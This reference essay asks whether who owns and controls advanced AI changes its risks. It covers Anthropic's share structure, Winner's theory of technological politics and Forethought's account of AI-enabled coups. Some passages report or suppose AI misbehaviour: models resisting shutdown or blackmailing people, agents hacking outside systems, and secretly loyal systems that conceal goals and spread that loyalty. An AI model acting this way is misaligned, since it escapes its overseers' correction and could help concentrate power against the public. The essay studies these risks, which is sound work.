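# Does it matter for the risks of advanced AI who owns and controls it?

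## What it means to own or control an AI system, and which risks could depend on it

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems are programs that learn from very large amounts of data and can then write, reason, produce software and carry out long tasks with little supervision. A few organisations, known as frontier developers, train the most capable ones. Many researchers and several of these developers think such systems could do harm on a very large scale, but they disagree about whether the danger depends on who is in charge. Some think it comes from the people who command the systems, or from what those people are rewarded for. Others expect a sufficiently capable system to be dangerous whoever controls it. Still others argue that the technology favours certain kinds of owner, which would leave less choice about who owns it than there appears to be.

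People on every side of this argument use "owns" to cover several things that can be separate. Strictly, ownership is a set of legal rights: shares in a developer, the votes attached to them, intellectual property and a claim to profits. Control is the practical ability to decide how to train, release, use, change or shut off a system, whoever holds the legal rights.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control more broadly, as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Two of its points also apply to the narrower sense. First, control is relative to a particular person or group and comes in levels, so a customer can have full control over what a chatbot does with a spreadsheet but no say in whether the chatbot is discontinued. Second, control requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, so a board of directors has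 authority over its company's model but little control if it cannot find out what the model is doing.

Much of the practical control over an AI system comes from things other than shares in the company that developed it. A trained model consists of its weights, the numbers learned in training, and anyone who has a copy and enough hardware can run it. A thief who copies the weights therefore gains a great deal of control without any legal right to it. A developer that keeps the weights on its own or rented servers can cut off one customer or all of them. The developer of an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download and run, can keep its legal rights but gives up most of its say over how the model is used. It also cannot withdraw the model, because nobody can recall copies that have already spread.

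Control also includes choosing the training aims, which in practice falls to the managers and technical staff who decide what behaviour training will reward. Terms of use come later and bind people outside the company. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, describes such terms as a form of private governance, because a company can use its contract to decide what research is permissible or whose account to suspend, and the people affected can rarely negotiate. He also argues against looking at model ownership alone, since several competing models may depend on the same cloud provider or chip supplier.

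### Who holds what at Anthropic

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, is a useful example of how these powers can be separated, because it recently had to describe its arrangements to investors. It listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange on 19 November 2026, in an offering that valued it at around $1.5 trillion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that US companies file before selling shares to the public, describes how the rights are divided among five classes of shares.

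| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors, founders | One per share | Yes |
| N | Strategic business partners | None, with narrow legal exceptions | Yes |
| F | A company whose members are the seven founders | 50.1% of the total on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
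| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Anthropic's seven founders together hold about 10% of the company, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*. Their voting majority comes from one Class F share, which pays them nothing. A majority of the founders, meaning at least four, decides how to cast it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Each founder also has about 1.6% of the votes through ordinary shares, Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports. If all seven vote the same way, they control roughly 61% of the total.

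Anthropic's trust is a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. It formally chooses most of the seven directors, but it chooses only three on its own. Another three answer to the other shareholders, among whom the founders have the majority. The trust nominates the seventh, but Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the appointment needs the consent of a board committee that the founders will probably control. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

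Amazon and Google are in almost the opposite position to the founders. They own 14.7% and 13.7% of Anthropic, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. Amazon's stake would rise to 23.8% if it converted all its convertible loans to the company into stock. All of this stock is Class N, which carries no ordinary votes.

Amazon and Google have another kind of influence, though. They rent Anthropic its chips, resell its models and sell AI that competes with them, as Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*. Anthropic has promised to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud services and $110 billion on Amazon's, "regardless of actual usage", according to its IPO filing as quoted by thezvi. It has also agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing from SpaceXAI, a rival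 developer that is part of Elon Musk's SpaceX, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Contracts limit how suppliers may use their position, but a supplier that cut off capacity could still interrupt training or take Claude away from customers without using any shareholder votes.

Customers decide what tasks to give the model, within terms that Anthropic writes. Governments have power over everyone involved. Delaware law requires Anthropic, as a public benefit corporation, to balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and its stated public purpose. The European Union's AI Act, as Marciniak notes, requires some organisations that deploy high-risk systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights. A state with jurisdiction over a developer or its data centres can also order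 a model off the market without any change in who owns the developer.

It is reasonably clear that many shareholders own Claude, but the list of shareholders is a poor guide to who decides what Claude does.

### The other frontier developers

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, remains private. The backers of its latest funding round include investment firms, the Japanese group SoftBank and a group of investors from the United Arab Emirates, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). Pritchard (2026), in *Who Owns ChatGPT?*, puts Microsoft's stake at 27% and that of the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, at 26%, and notes that only the foundation appoints the board. A restructuring left the foundation in control of the commercial business, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share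 Rights* (2026). Both percentages may have fallen as new investors came in. SoftBank alone has invested $64.6 billion for about 13%, the Arabic-language news site Arab48 (2026) reports.

Elon Musk's xAI now belongs to SpaceX, which went public in June 2026. The listing concentrated power with Musk, according to The Straits Times, whereas Anthropic's structure spreads the decisive vote over seven people. The Saudi company Humain invested $3 billion in xAI shortly before the merger, and Nairametrics expected that stake to turn into SpaceX shares.

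Google and Meta build their models inside large listed companies, so their AI businesses have no separate shareholders. An investor who wants a vote on Google's Gemini models has to buy voting shares in its parent company, Alphabet, which also includes the search engine and the advertising business. In China, DeepSeek, known for its open-weight models, was close to raising $12 billion in October 2026. The investors would get a claim on the company, but no control over copies of its models that other people have already downloaded.

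### Four kinds of risk

Which of these arrangements matters depends on the risk being considered. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) sort risks by whether the main responsibility lies with people who use AI to do harm, systems that pursue the wrong goals, or the way AI changes a whole society. Comparing owners requires slightly different categories: misalignment, misuse, careless accidents and power concentration.

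An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. For example, a model might resist shutdown or blackmail people to stay in operation, according to Anthropic's prospectus, as reported in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. An owner with good intentions could still have a misaligned system, because it is difficult to give a system the intended aims.

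Misuse is harm that people do with a system that does what they ask. The prospectus mentions weapons and cyberattacks. The person misusing the system may be a customer, someone who has stolen the weights, or the owner. The difference matters a good deal for policy because a responsible owner can screen customers and guard the weights, but nobody inside the company is well placed to screen the owner.

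Careless accidents are harms that nobody wanted and that more testing, patience or maintenance would probably have prevented. They can happen even if the system has no aim of its own. For example, a vendor might skip a test to meet a deadline, and a hospital might then install a model that misreads images from one brand of scanner. Grey and Segerie treat accidents as something that makes the other risks worse, rather than as a separate category. This section separates them because how careful an organisation is could plausibly depend on who runs it and what pressures they face.

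Power concentration is a shift of economic, political or military power to a few people or organizations that others can no longer check. It can happen while every system works as designed and nobody breaks a law. An organization can be large without concentrating power in this way. Marciniak thinks the danger to people's rights is greatest when a service is important to economic or social life, its provider is hard to replace, and its decisions are opaque and cannot be effectively reviewed. A company can meet all four conditions even if its model gives accurate answers.

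Grey and Segerie expect most real harms to combine several causes. For example, if someone steals a model's weights because security was lax and then uses them for an attack, the harm involves both carelessness and misuse. They call a risk catastrophic when it affects about a tenth of the world's population but leaves recovery possible, and existential when humanity could never recover its full potential. Below, "catastrophe" means harm of either kind.

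### A simple formula

A small piece of arithmetic, this reference's own illustration, helps to show where the disagreement lies. Take one system and one controller. Let *a* be the chance that the system does what its controller wants, *m* the chance that the controller wants something catastrophic, and *d* the chance that a system which does not do what its controller wants causes a catastrophe. There are then two routes to disaster. Either the system escapes its controller's wishes and does catastrophic harm, or it obeys a controller who wants catastrophic harm. Adding the two gives:

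Risk = (1 − *a*)*d* + *am*

Suppose that an uncontrolled system is certain to cause a catastrophe (*d* = 1) and that nobody is good at controlling such systems (*a* = 0.05). The risk is about 95% with a fairly trustworthy controller, for whom *m* is 1%, and 96% with a much worse one, for whom *m* is 20%, so the choice of controller makes almost no difference. If *a* is 0.9 instead, the same change of controller raises the risk from about 11% to 28%. In general, a rise in *m* adds *a* times that rise to the total risk, so the controller's character matters in proportion to how well the system obeys.

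The value of obedience depends on who gives the orders. Raising *a* lowers the risk only if *d* is greater than *m*. If an uncontrolled system had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and its controller had a 20% chance of wanting one, raising *a* from 0.5 to 0.9 would increase the risk from 15% to 19%. The numbers are only illustrative, but the example shows how two people can agree that a certain owner is dangerous and still disagree about whether solving the technical problem of obedience would help.

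The formula fits some of the four risks better than others. Carelessness lowers *a* if a developer releases a system it has barely tested, or raises *d* if someone connects that system to a power grid with no means of shutting it off. Misuse by customers breaks the assumption of a single controller. If a million users each had an independent one-in-a-million chance of wanting a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them did would be about 63%, and the outcome would then depend largely on whether the owner's safeguards stopped that person. A deliberate seizure of power belongs under *m* if it counts as a catastrophe. The formula has a real gap, since no term covers the slow kind of power concentration that no one planned.

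Even so, the main positions translate fairly directly into claims about *a* and *m*. If the danger lies with whoever commands the AI, the owner changes *m*. If it lies in what owners are rewarded for, the owner mostly changes *a*, because a developer in a hurry spends less effort on making its systems do what it wants. Those who think it does not matter who builds advanced AI believe that *a* is near zero for everyone, so multiplying it by *m* makes little difference. And if the technology determines who will own it, a society largely settles *a* and *m* when it decides to build it, whatever it later intends to do about ownership.

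## Can a technology have politics? Langdon Winner's argument and its critics

People argued about whether a machine can favour one arrangement of power over another long before anyone worried about who owns AI. Much of the vocabulary comes from *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1986), an essay by the American political theorist Langdon Winner, first published in 1980. Winner uses "politics" to mean arrangements of power and authority among people, and what people do within them. He asks whether a thing's design, or merely having it, can give some people power at the expense of others.

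Winner objects to taking literally the common maxim that only the social or economic system around a technology matters, never the technology itself. He concedes that the maxim is a useful corrective for people who write about the computer's effects on society without asking who developed it or why. He also accepts it as an antidote to naive technological determinism, the idea that technology develops by a logic of its own and then moulds society to fit. But if the maxim were literally true, researchers who had found out which powerful people were behind a machine would have nothing more to learn from the machine, and a study of reactors would look much like a study of taxation. Winner wants researchers to examine the hardware as well as the social forces behind it.

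### Designs that settle a dispute

Some technologies are flexible, meaning that people could have built them differently or left them alone, and the version they chose settled who has power. Winner's clearest example is a Chicago factory that made reaping machines. In the mid-1880s its owner, Cyrus McCormick II, installed largely untested pneumatic moulding machines in the foundry at an estimated cost of $500,000. The machines made worse castings at a higher cost than the old process, and the factory abandoned them after three years, which suggests that he had not installed them to save money.

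The historian Robert Ozanne, whom Winner follows here, found a better explanation in McCormick's fight with the National Union of Iron Molders. The skilled workers in McCormick's foundry had organised the union's Chicago branch, but unskilled workers could run the new machines. The union was gone by the time the factory gave up the machines.

A defender of the neutral-tool view, on which a technology has no values or politics of its own, would say this story is about McCormick rather than his machines. Winner answers that anyone who asks only how well people used the machines will look at the castings and miss McCormick's purpose, which he had achieved by installing the machines. That is good advice about what to investigate, but the case is fairly weak evidence that the machines themselves had politics. An owner on good terms with the union could have bought the same machines and trained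 its members to run them.

The mechanical tomato harvester is a stronger case, because nobody seems to have meant any harm. Researchers at the University of California worked on it from the late 1940s. It cuts the plants and shakes the fruit loose, harvesting a row in one pass, whereas crews of pickers used to go through a field three or four times. Plant breeders developed harder, less tasty tomatoes to survive the handling. The machine saved about five to seven dollars a ton but cost more than $50,000, so it made sense only for very large growers. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, while the state's tomato production rose substantially. By the late 1970s mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs.

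An organisation representing farm workers sued the university for spending public money on research that helped a few private interests. The university replied that the same reasoning would rule out all research with any practical use. William Friedland and Amy Barton, who studied the controversy, concluded that the inventors had not wanted to concentrate the industry. Winner accepts this but thinks that asking about intentions misses what happened. Agricultural research had favoured large businesses for decades, so small growers were at a disadvantage before anyone drew up a plan. Winner's figures do not show how many small growers would have gone out of business anyway. Still, the machine's size and price plausibly helped push small growers out of business, whoever bought it.

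Winner argues that people have the most freedom to shape a technology when they first introduce it. After that, their choices become fixed in equipment, investments and habits, so he compares the early decisions to founding laws. People can sometimes still redesign a technology later. For example, adding electronic sorters to the harvester changed its effect on the balance of wealth and power in California farming.

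### Technologies that bring an arrangement of power with them

Winner then considers a stronger claim, which he finds more troubling, that some technologies are inherently political. Such a technology requires, or strongly favours, a particular arrangement of power, so people who adopt it get that arrangement too, and redesigning it would make little difference.

Friedrich Engels, Karl Marx's collaborator, argued for a version of this in 1872. He asked anarchists to suppose that a revolution had already given workers collective ownership of the land and the factories. Even then, he thought, authority would remain in a different form. In a cotton mill, many different tasks have to fit together at the pace the steam engine sets, so workers have to keep regular hours and obey whoever coordinates them, or production stops. He described the machinery of a big factory as "much more despotic than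 the small capitalists who employ workers ever have been".

Marx seems to have disagreed. As Winner reads the first volume of *Capital*, Marx expected mechanisation to make the factory hierarchy obsolete and thought the capitalist form of industry preserved it. The two allies therefore differed on whether new owners could run the same machines without that hierarchy.

Winner thinks people who argue this way often leave their claim unclear, so he draws two distinctions. The first is between technologies that *require* an arrangement of power, in the practical sense in which a car requires wheels, and technologies that are only *strongly compatible* with one, so that other arrangements are possible but less natural. The second is between arrangements *internal* to the technical system, which cover the people who run it, and *external* arrangements, which cover the society around it. His main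 examples can be classified roughly as follows.

| Technology | Arrangement of power | Strength of the claim | Where it applies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cotton mill | Workers obey a central authority | Required | Internal |
| Ship at sea | One captain and an obedient crew | Required | Internal |
| Solar power | Local, democratic management | Strongly compatible | External |
| Atom bomb | A rigid, closed chain of command | Required | Internal, with a risk of spreading |
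| Plutonium fuel | Surveillance and weaker civil liberties | Strong pressure | Both |

Plato and Engels both use the example of a ship. Plato thought no reasonable person would run one democratically, and he used the comparison to argue for firm authority in the state. Winner qualifies this by noting that a ship at the dock needs only a caretaker. Even a real requirement for authority may hold only while people are operating the technology in a certain way.

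In the 1970s, advocates of solar power argued that it makes more sense to build solar equipment in many small units than in a few large plants, and that communities can understand and manage small units themselves. This is a much more modest claim than saying that solar power *requires* democracy. Winner doubts even the modest claim. He expects the social effects of renewable energy to depend on the particular hardware and on the institutions that people create to supply the energy.

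Winner has no such doubts about the atom bomb. He argues that it is so lethal that its owner must keep it under a centralised, strictly hierarchical chain of command, closed to anything that might make its workings unpredictable. He says this holds whatever the type of regime or the character of its rulers. A democracy that owns a bomb needs an authoritarian organisation to manage it, and has to stop that organisation's habits from spreading into the rest of public life.

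Winner's claim is only about how people have to organise themselves around the bomb. He never says that every possessor is equally likely to use it. A democracy and a dictatorship could have the same chain of command but very different leaders.

Winner admits that the bomb is a special case. For most large systems, it is harder to tell whether they require a particular political arrangement or are only strongly compatible with it. The business historian Alfred Chandler gathered extensive evidence that railways, and later the production of electricity and chemicals, needed large hierarchies of professional managers. Others point to automobile assembly teams in Sweden and worker-managed plants in Yugoslavia as signs that workers could run such systems themselves. Winner leaves the dispute open. He thinks the evidence shows that large technical systems are strongly compatible with central management,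 but not that they need it. Calling something "necessary" also involves a judgement about what people are prepared to give up. A railway run by its workers might operate less smoothly, and someone could reasonably accept that in exchange for worker control. In practice, he says, people tend to dismiss such arguments by replying that this is no way to run a railroad.

That reasoning is central to Winner's account of plutonium. In the 1970s the nuclear industry was considering recycling plutonium from used reactor fuel. The legal scholar Russell Ayres studied the consequences of the risk that thieves or terrorists might steal some of it. He expected pressure to create a powerful central authority and to weaken the checks imposed by courts and legislatures. If a theft happened, he thought, the case for searching the whole country would be overwhelming. Winner lists background checks, covert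 surveillance, wiretapping and emergency measures under martial law among the likely consequences. Nothing strictly forces a government to do any of this, but once the plutonium exists, each measure will look like common sense and people who object will look like dreamers. The plutonium argument is therefore partly a prediction about how frightened people reason, which makes it less certain than the claim about the bomb.

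Winner ends with a "both/and" position. Some technologies are flexible and others are not, and a single large system can have both flexible and intractable parts. For intractable technologies, the important decision is whether to adopt them at all, and he says neither capitalism nor socialism could significantly change their political effects afterwards.

### The dispute over the Long Island bridges

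Readers mostly remember the essay for a three-paragraph example. About two hundred low overpasses cross the parkways of Long Island, outside New York City, some with as little as nine feet of clearance at the kerb. Winner says that Robert Moses, who directed much of the region's public building from the 1920s to the 1970s, kept them low to shut out twelve-foot-tall buses. That would have made it harder for poor and black New Yorkers, who normally used public transport, to reach the public park at Jones Beach. Winner took the story from Robert Caro's biography of Moses.

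Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, re-examined the evidence and found it thin. Caro's account of the motive rests on two conversations, one with an engineer who had worked for Moses and the other, almost half a century after the event, with a regional planner who had measured some of the bridges and drawn his own conclusion. Parkways all over the United States barred buses and other commercial vehicles, and Joerges found only one exception, so Moses could hardly have let them in. Higher bridges would also have cost considerably more. There were other ways to reach the beaches, including ordinary roads, and Long Island had a railway. Joerges calls Moses an undemocratic scoundrel and accepts that he vetoed a railway branch to Jones Beach, but thinks the bridges are poor evidence against him.

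The ban on buses weakens the claim about Moses's motive more than the general point about design. A later administration could lift the ban in a day, but tall buses still could not get through until it rebuilt the bridges.

Woolgar and Cooper (1999), in *Do artefacts have ambivalence?*, responded to the story with a bus timetable. Berry (2015) recalled on a historians' mailing list that they had considered printing it on its own as "the shortest definitive refutation ever published". But they did not think it settled anything. They argued that nobody can establish Moses's intentions, and that the tale is like an urban legend, which changes and spreads whatever researchers discover. More broadly, they see technical objects as ambivalent, with no single correct account of what an object does.

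Joerges was unconvinced. In *Scams Cannot be Busted* (1999), he pointed out that urban legends have no known author or traceable source, while this story has both. He added that it is usually impractical for people dealing with an actual bridge to leave its meaning open. This seems right. A timetable is also weaker evidence than it looks. In the same exchange as Berry, the historian Thomas Haigh suggested that Caro may have been right about the original bridges and that buses later became lower.

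Williams (2026), in *On Bullshit Engines' Politics*, acknowledged the dispute but defended Winner, arguing that people build their values into things whether or not they know it. If so, establishing Moses's motives would not decide much. But without a documented intention, somebody has to show from the effects of each design that it favours one group, and the effects of the bridges are in doubt.

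The arguments about the bomb and plutonium don't depend on a secret motive, so they can hold even if the bridge story is false. But Joerges has a broader objection that could apply to them. He thinks the power of built things comes from authorisation, meaning who has the recognised right to decide about them and use them. A bridge or building always belongs to someone, and the rights to use it can change many times while the structure stays the same. He thinks physical form settles who may do what only rarely and in trivial ways. This account fits a beach road well but a bomb less well, because a bomb's physical properties are what make its possessor so anxious about who has authorisation.

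### Can a thing contain a value?

Most philosophers of technology now reject the neutral-tool view. Its fullest defence, Pitt's *Guns Don't Kill, People Kill* (2014), denies that technical objects have or contain values at all. Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, reconstructs Pitt as arguing that if a value were in an object in any interesting sense, people should be able to observe it there. Since they cannot, the argument goes, either the value is not there or the claim that it is there is trivial.

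Pitt makes the point with a plan of one of Moses's overpasses. He argues that anyone who claims the plan contains racism should be able to show where. The plan gives the height of the bridge, but that is a number like the depth of the roadbed, and nothing on the page marks either as a value. He also asks whose values a university football stadium is supposed to contain, since the president sees prestige in it and the players see a route to a professional career. For Pitt, a value is a person's or group's endorsement of some state of affairs, which motivates them to act. He accepts that engineers' decisions reflect what they care about, but sees nothing special about technology in this, since all human decisions do the same. He also worries that blaming machines lets people escape responsibility for what they choose to do with them.

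Miller replies that a value could be present but hard to see. Bars between the seats of city benches stop homeless people from sleeping there, and they work partly because most passers-by never notice them. He also thinks Pitt's definition of a value comes close to assuming the conclusion, since it is hard to see how an endorsement could be in a bench. Miller instead proposes a test under which an object embodies a value if its function is value-laden, the function needs certain physical features to work effectively, and nothing else reasonably justifies those features. The benches probably pass. If Joerges has his facts right, the Long Island bridges do not, because cost and the existing ban on buses would justify building them low. Miller offers the test only as a sufficient condition, so failing it does not prove that the bridges are neutral, but it leaves little support for the claim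 that they embody a value.

Miller's best argument is that values built into concrete and steel can outlast everyone who held them, whereas values in ordinary decisions can change when people change their minds. He illustrates this with the bridges, taking the story as true for the sake of argument. The New York subway is a safer example. Its builders could have made it accessible to people with disabilities when they designed it. Doing so now would mean digging much of it up, so today's managers are stuck with the old priorities even if they reject them.

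Kroes and van de Poel (2014), in *Can technology embody values?*, give a stricter account, in which an object embodies a value if its designed properties can help to achieve that value because someone designed the object for it. A sea dike embodies safety from flooding because its engineers aimed at safety and a sound dike provides it. A bread knife can kill, but it does not embody killing, because nobody designed it for that. A badly designed pacemaker does not embody the patient's well-being either, because the device does not deliver it, even though its makers intended it to.

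This definition gives a sensible answer to Pitt, since what engineers designed a dike to do is a matter of fact. But it leaves out the kind of case Winner considered most important. Nobody designed the tomato harvester to ruin small growers, so on this account it does not embody the concentration of farming, however reliably it had that effect. One possible answer is that designers acquire a duty to change a design once they know it regularly does harm. That seems right ethically, but someone trying to predict what a technology will do would learn more from the harvester's price than from its inventors' intentions.

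### What a new owner could change

Suppose a cooperative of small tomato growers had bought the harvesters. On the neutral-tool view, the results would depend on what the cooperative did with them. A change of owner could in principle change everything, but the legal transfer alone would change nothing, because the new owners might behave exactly like the old ones. Joerges would focus on the rights that came with ownership, such as who could use the machines and who could refuse. Woolgar and Cooper would probably decline to give a general answer.

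On Winner's account of flexible technologies, the cooperative could make a difference, but earlier decisions would constrain it. Its members might share a machine that none of them could afford alone, but the harvester would still be suited to very large fields and they would still need the tougher tomatoes. A new owner who arrived earlier would have more left to decide. Kroes and van de Poel's definition similarly implies that a new owner would inherit whatever values the designers had successfully built in and would have to redesign the machine to replace them.

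A new owner can change much less about an inherently political technology. If Engels was right about the cotton mill, workers who owned it would still have to take orders inside it, although they could choose who gave the orders and share the profits. A democracy that took over a dictatorship's bombs would need much the same chain of command, but it might well make different decisions about when to use them. Anyone who claims that ownership makes no difference therefore has to say what it makes no difference to. Winner's argument covers the organisation that a technology needs and leaves open what the people in charge will do with it.

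AI systems complicate all of these positions because they can keep changing after their designers have finished. A system that learns from its surroundings can lose a value that its designers built in, or pick up one that nobody chose. It also works alongside human operators and institutional rules, which a new owner could change without touching the model. Someone who controls training can also alter the model's behaviour, which is much easier than rebuilding the two hundred bridges in Winner's example. In these respects an AI system looks like a very flexible technology.

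It may also have less flexible parts. Keymolen and van der Haak (2026), in *Artificial Intentions*, apply both of Winner's ideas to AI in government and conclude that it is both inherently political and open to design. They argue that AI's need for data, expertise and infrastructure leads governments to partner with private companies, which can increase the private sector's power in government. This doesn't settle whether advanced AI in general favours one kind of owner. But if they are right about government, a ministry that bought its AI system outright could set the system's rules and still depend on outside companies to keep it running.

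## The view that the danger lies with whoever commands the AI

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a 2024 Nobel laureate, stated this view briefly in *The AI Safety Debate Is All Wrong* (Project Syndicate, 2024). He argued that people can use any technology for good or bad, so what ultimately matters is who controls it, what their objectives are and which regulations they face. He thought the public was worried about the wrong issues, partly because people tend to imagine AI as human.

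Acemoglu does not think technologies are neutral until somebody uses them, though his argument starts out like the neutral-tool view. In *Pope Leo could’ve gone further in his encyclical on AI* (2026), he praised the Pope for writing that technology is never neutral. His main criticism was that the Pope had not asked what people should design AI to do. Acemoglu thinks AI could develop in several directions and that the industry has chosen to imitate people and automate their work. On this account, whoever controls a technology also decides what kind of technology it becomes. Whether it is desirable, he wrote, "depends on who controls it and on the ideology and interests that guide them".

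His explanation of more recent events fits the view less well. In autumn 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked outside systems, he asked in The Korea Times' *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (2026) which humans, and whose objectives, AI was supposed to be aligned with. He pointed out that the leaders of AI companies have rather different interests from American workers or people in poor countries. But he blamed the hacking itself on training that relentlessly rewards narrow measures, such as user approval and test scores. Nobody in command seems to have wanted the hacking. The economist Joshua Gans (2026), in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, replied that a person always chooses the objective that a system learns from. This makes the people in charge responsible for the hacking even if they didn't plan it.

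Acemoglu still thinks the nearer danger is who has control. He told elDiarioAR, in *Daron Acemoglu, Nobel de Economía*, that he could not rule out a killer machine, but that he worried more about democratic institutions losing control because a handful of companies were developing AI to automate work and centralise power. With Arda Gitmez and Mehdi Shadmehr, he has also built a mathematical model of one way this could happen (June 2026). As Sözcü's *Yapay zeka demokrasiyi yok edecek* describes it, the model starts with a stable democracy. As machines take over more of the work, wealth accumulates with the owners of capital, who must choose between sharing it and supporting repression. Repression becomes more attractive to them as automation advances. A model like this can show that the reasoning is consistent, but not how often real elites would choose repression.

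### Why rulers have always needed other people

Wealthy people who wanted to end a democracy would still have to get past its courts, its voters and its army. The most developed account of how AI could help them do so is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar wrote for Forethought, a research organisation that studies AI strategy. They consider two kinds of coup. In a military coup, officers replace the government by using or threatening force. In an executive coup, a sitting head of state removes the checks on his power until none of them works.

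Either kind takes a lot of help. Davidson explained why in a 2025 interview on the podcast AXRP (episode *46*), drawing on a book by Naunihal Singh. Soldiers do not want to fight each other, so in a crisis most of them try to end up on the winning side. Plotters seize radio stations and important buildings to convince each unit that the others have already joined them. If everyone believes it, a few battalions can be enough, even if most of the army would have preferred the old government.

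In an established democracy, plotters rarely get that far. Soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect their colleagues to be loyal too, so an officer who proposed a coup would expect the others to arrest him. Even a successful plotter then has to run the country. Davidson mentioned a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular across society that it handed power back to a more democratic one. Executive coups face similar resistance, because a head of state needs officials to carry out his policies, and they can stall, refuse or go to the press.

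Forethought argues that rulers' dependence on other people spreads power through a society, whatever its constitution says. Even a dictator needs soldiers, civil servants and a workforce. If AI systems and robots could do all of those jobs, he would need none of these people, and strikes and mass resignations would lose most of their force. He could later replace the allies who had helped him into power. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies might also have less reason to care whether its citizens prospered, much as oil revenue makes some states less accountable.

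All of this assumes AI that outperforms the top human experts at tasks such as strategy, hacking and weapons design, and robots good enough to replace soldiers. The authors said clearly that the systems of 2025 fell well short. AI has improved a good deal since, but armies still consist of people, so the strongest version of the argument does not yet apply.

### Three ways AI could remove the check

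The simplest way is to give leaders a workforce that is loyal only to them. Forethought does not expect this to happen by default, since there will be pressure to make government and military systems obey the law. But leaders have reasons to want obedient systems long before they consider a coup. Suppose an army buys robot soldiers during a confrontation with a rival power. The head of state insists that the robots follow his orders because he is the commander-in-chief, and the army is too rushed to decide what they should do if an order is illegal. Some of the robots would then carry out illegal orders that a human soldier could refuse.

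The law might not prevent this. Davidson told AXRP that current US law might well allow robots that follow the president's instructions, although he thought this would go against the intention of the Constitution, which makes no provision for a robot army. He also thought the loyalty of perhaps a tenth of the forces would be enough for the plotter, if the rest were designed to do nothing in a constitutional crisis. This is similar to Singh's point about battalions, except that nobody would have to persuade the loyal forces to take part.

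A second possibility is that an AI system could be secretly loyal to one person while appearing to serve the law or its customers. Forethought is most worried about the leaders of AI companies in this case, especially once AI does most of the work of developing AI. A system with a secret loyalty could pass it on to the systems it helps to build, including military ones, and few people would be able to notice. Researchers have already made experimental models that conceal a goal until they can act on it, but doing the same in a system that armies and outside experts will examine is much harder.

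The third route is exclusive access to decisive capabilities. A few executives or officials might keep the most capable systems for themselves, perhaps for legitimate reasons such as security. If those systems could do AI research better than people, their developer might also pull far ahead of everyone else. Those few people could then use the AI to plan political campaigns, find gaps in the law, break into military systems or design new weapons without relying on human staff who might raise the alarm.

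These routes do not seem equally plausible on their own. Davidson thought a head of state with a loyal robot army would not need brilliant advice from AI, because the plan would be obvious. He was much less sure that exclusive access would be enough without loyal systems already in place. It might be enough if superintelligent AI could quickly design overwhelming weapons and a few automated factories could build them, but he acknowledged that this depends on some of the more science-fictional claims about AI. Someone with exclusive access would probably use it to get loyal systems installed, openly or secretly.

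### Who would be in a position to do it

Forethought considers heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects the most likely to stage such a coup. It does not include shareholders, since shares alone do not give anyone the access a coup requires. On this view, ownership matters only to the extent that it determines who has control.

Heads of state and company leaders would face almost opposite difficulties. A company's leaders have access to its best systems from the start but no authority over the army, so they would have to keep their systems' loyalty secret, and someone might discover it years later with a better test. A modern army would also use hundreds of specialised systems, and Davidson told AXRP that controlling all of them through one hidden loyalty might be too hard. A president would have to do more to get the best AI, but could demand loyal systems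 openly and claim a legal right to them. Davidson considered autocracies such as China and Russia to be at very high risk because their rulers have already removed many of the checks on their power.

Forethought suspects that many people who might seize power are opportunists, who would act only if they had an easy chance, and counts this as a reason for optimism. If so, looking for a trustworthy owner is less useful than it sounds, because a person who seemed trustworthy without that chance might behave differently with it. It would matter more to prevent any single person from controlling enough AI to seize power, which is the aim of most of the safeguards Forethought recommends.

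### How experts rank the risk

The largest recent survey relevant to this is a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see each other's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for three rounds of questions between September and November 2025, and 214 of them completed every round.

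Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, from a list of 24. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses or a global collapse of democracy. The experts did this twice, once assuming that governments and companies would take no new measures and once assuming that they would make practical, cost-effective efforts.

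| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, no new measures | With practical measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

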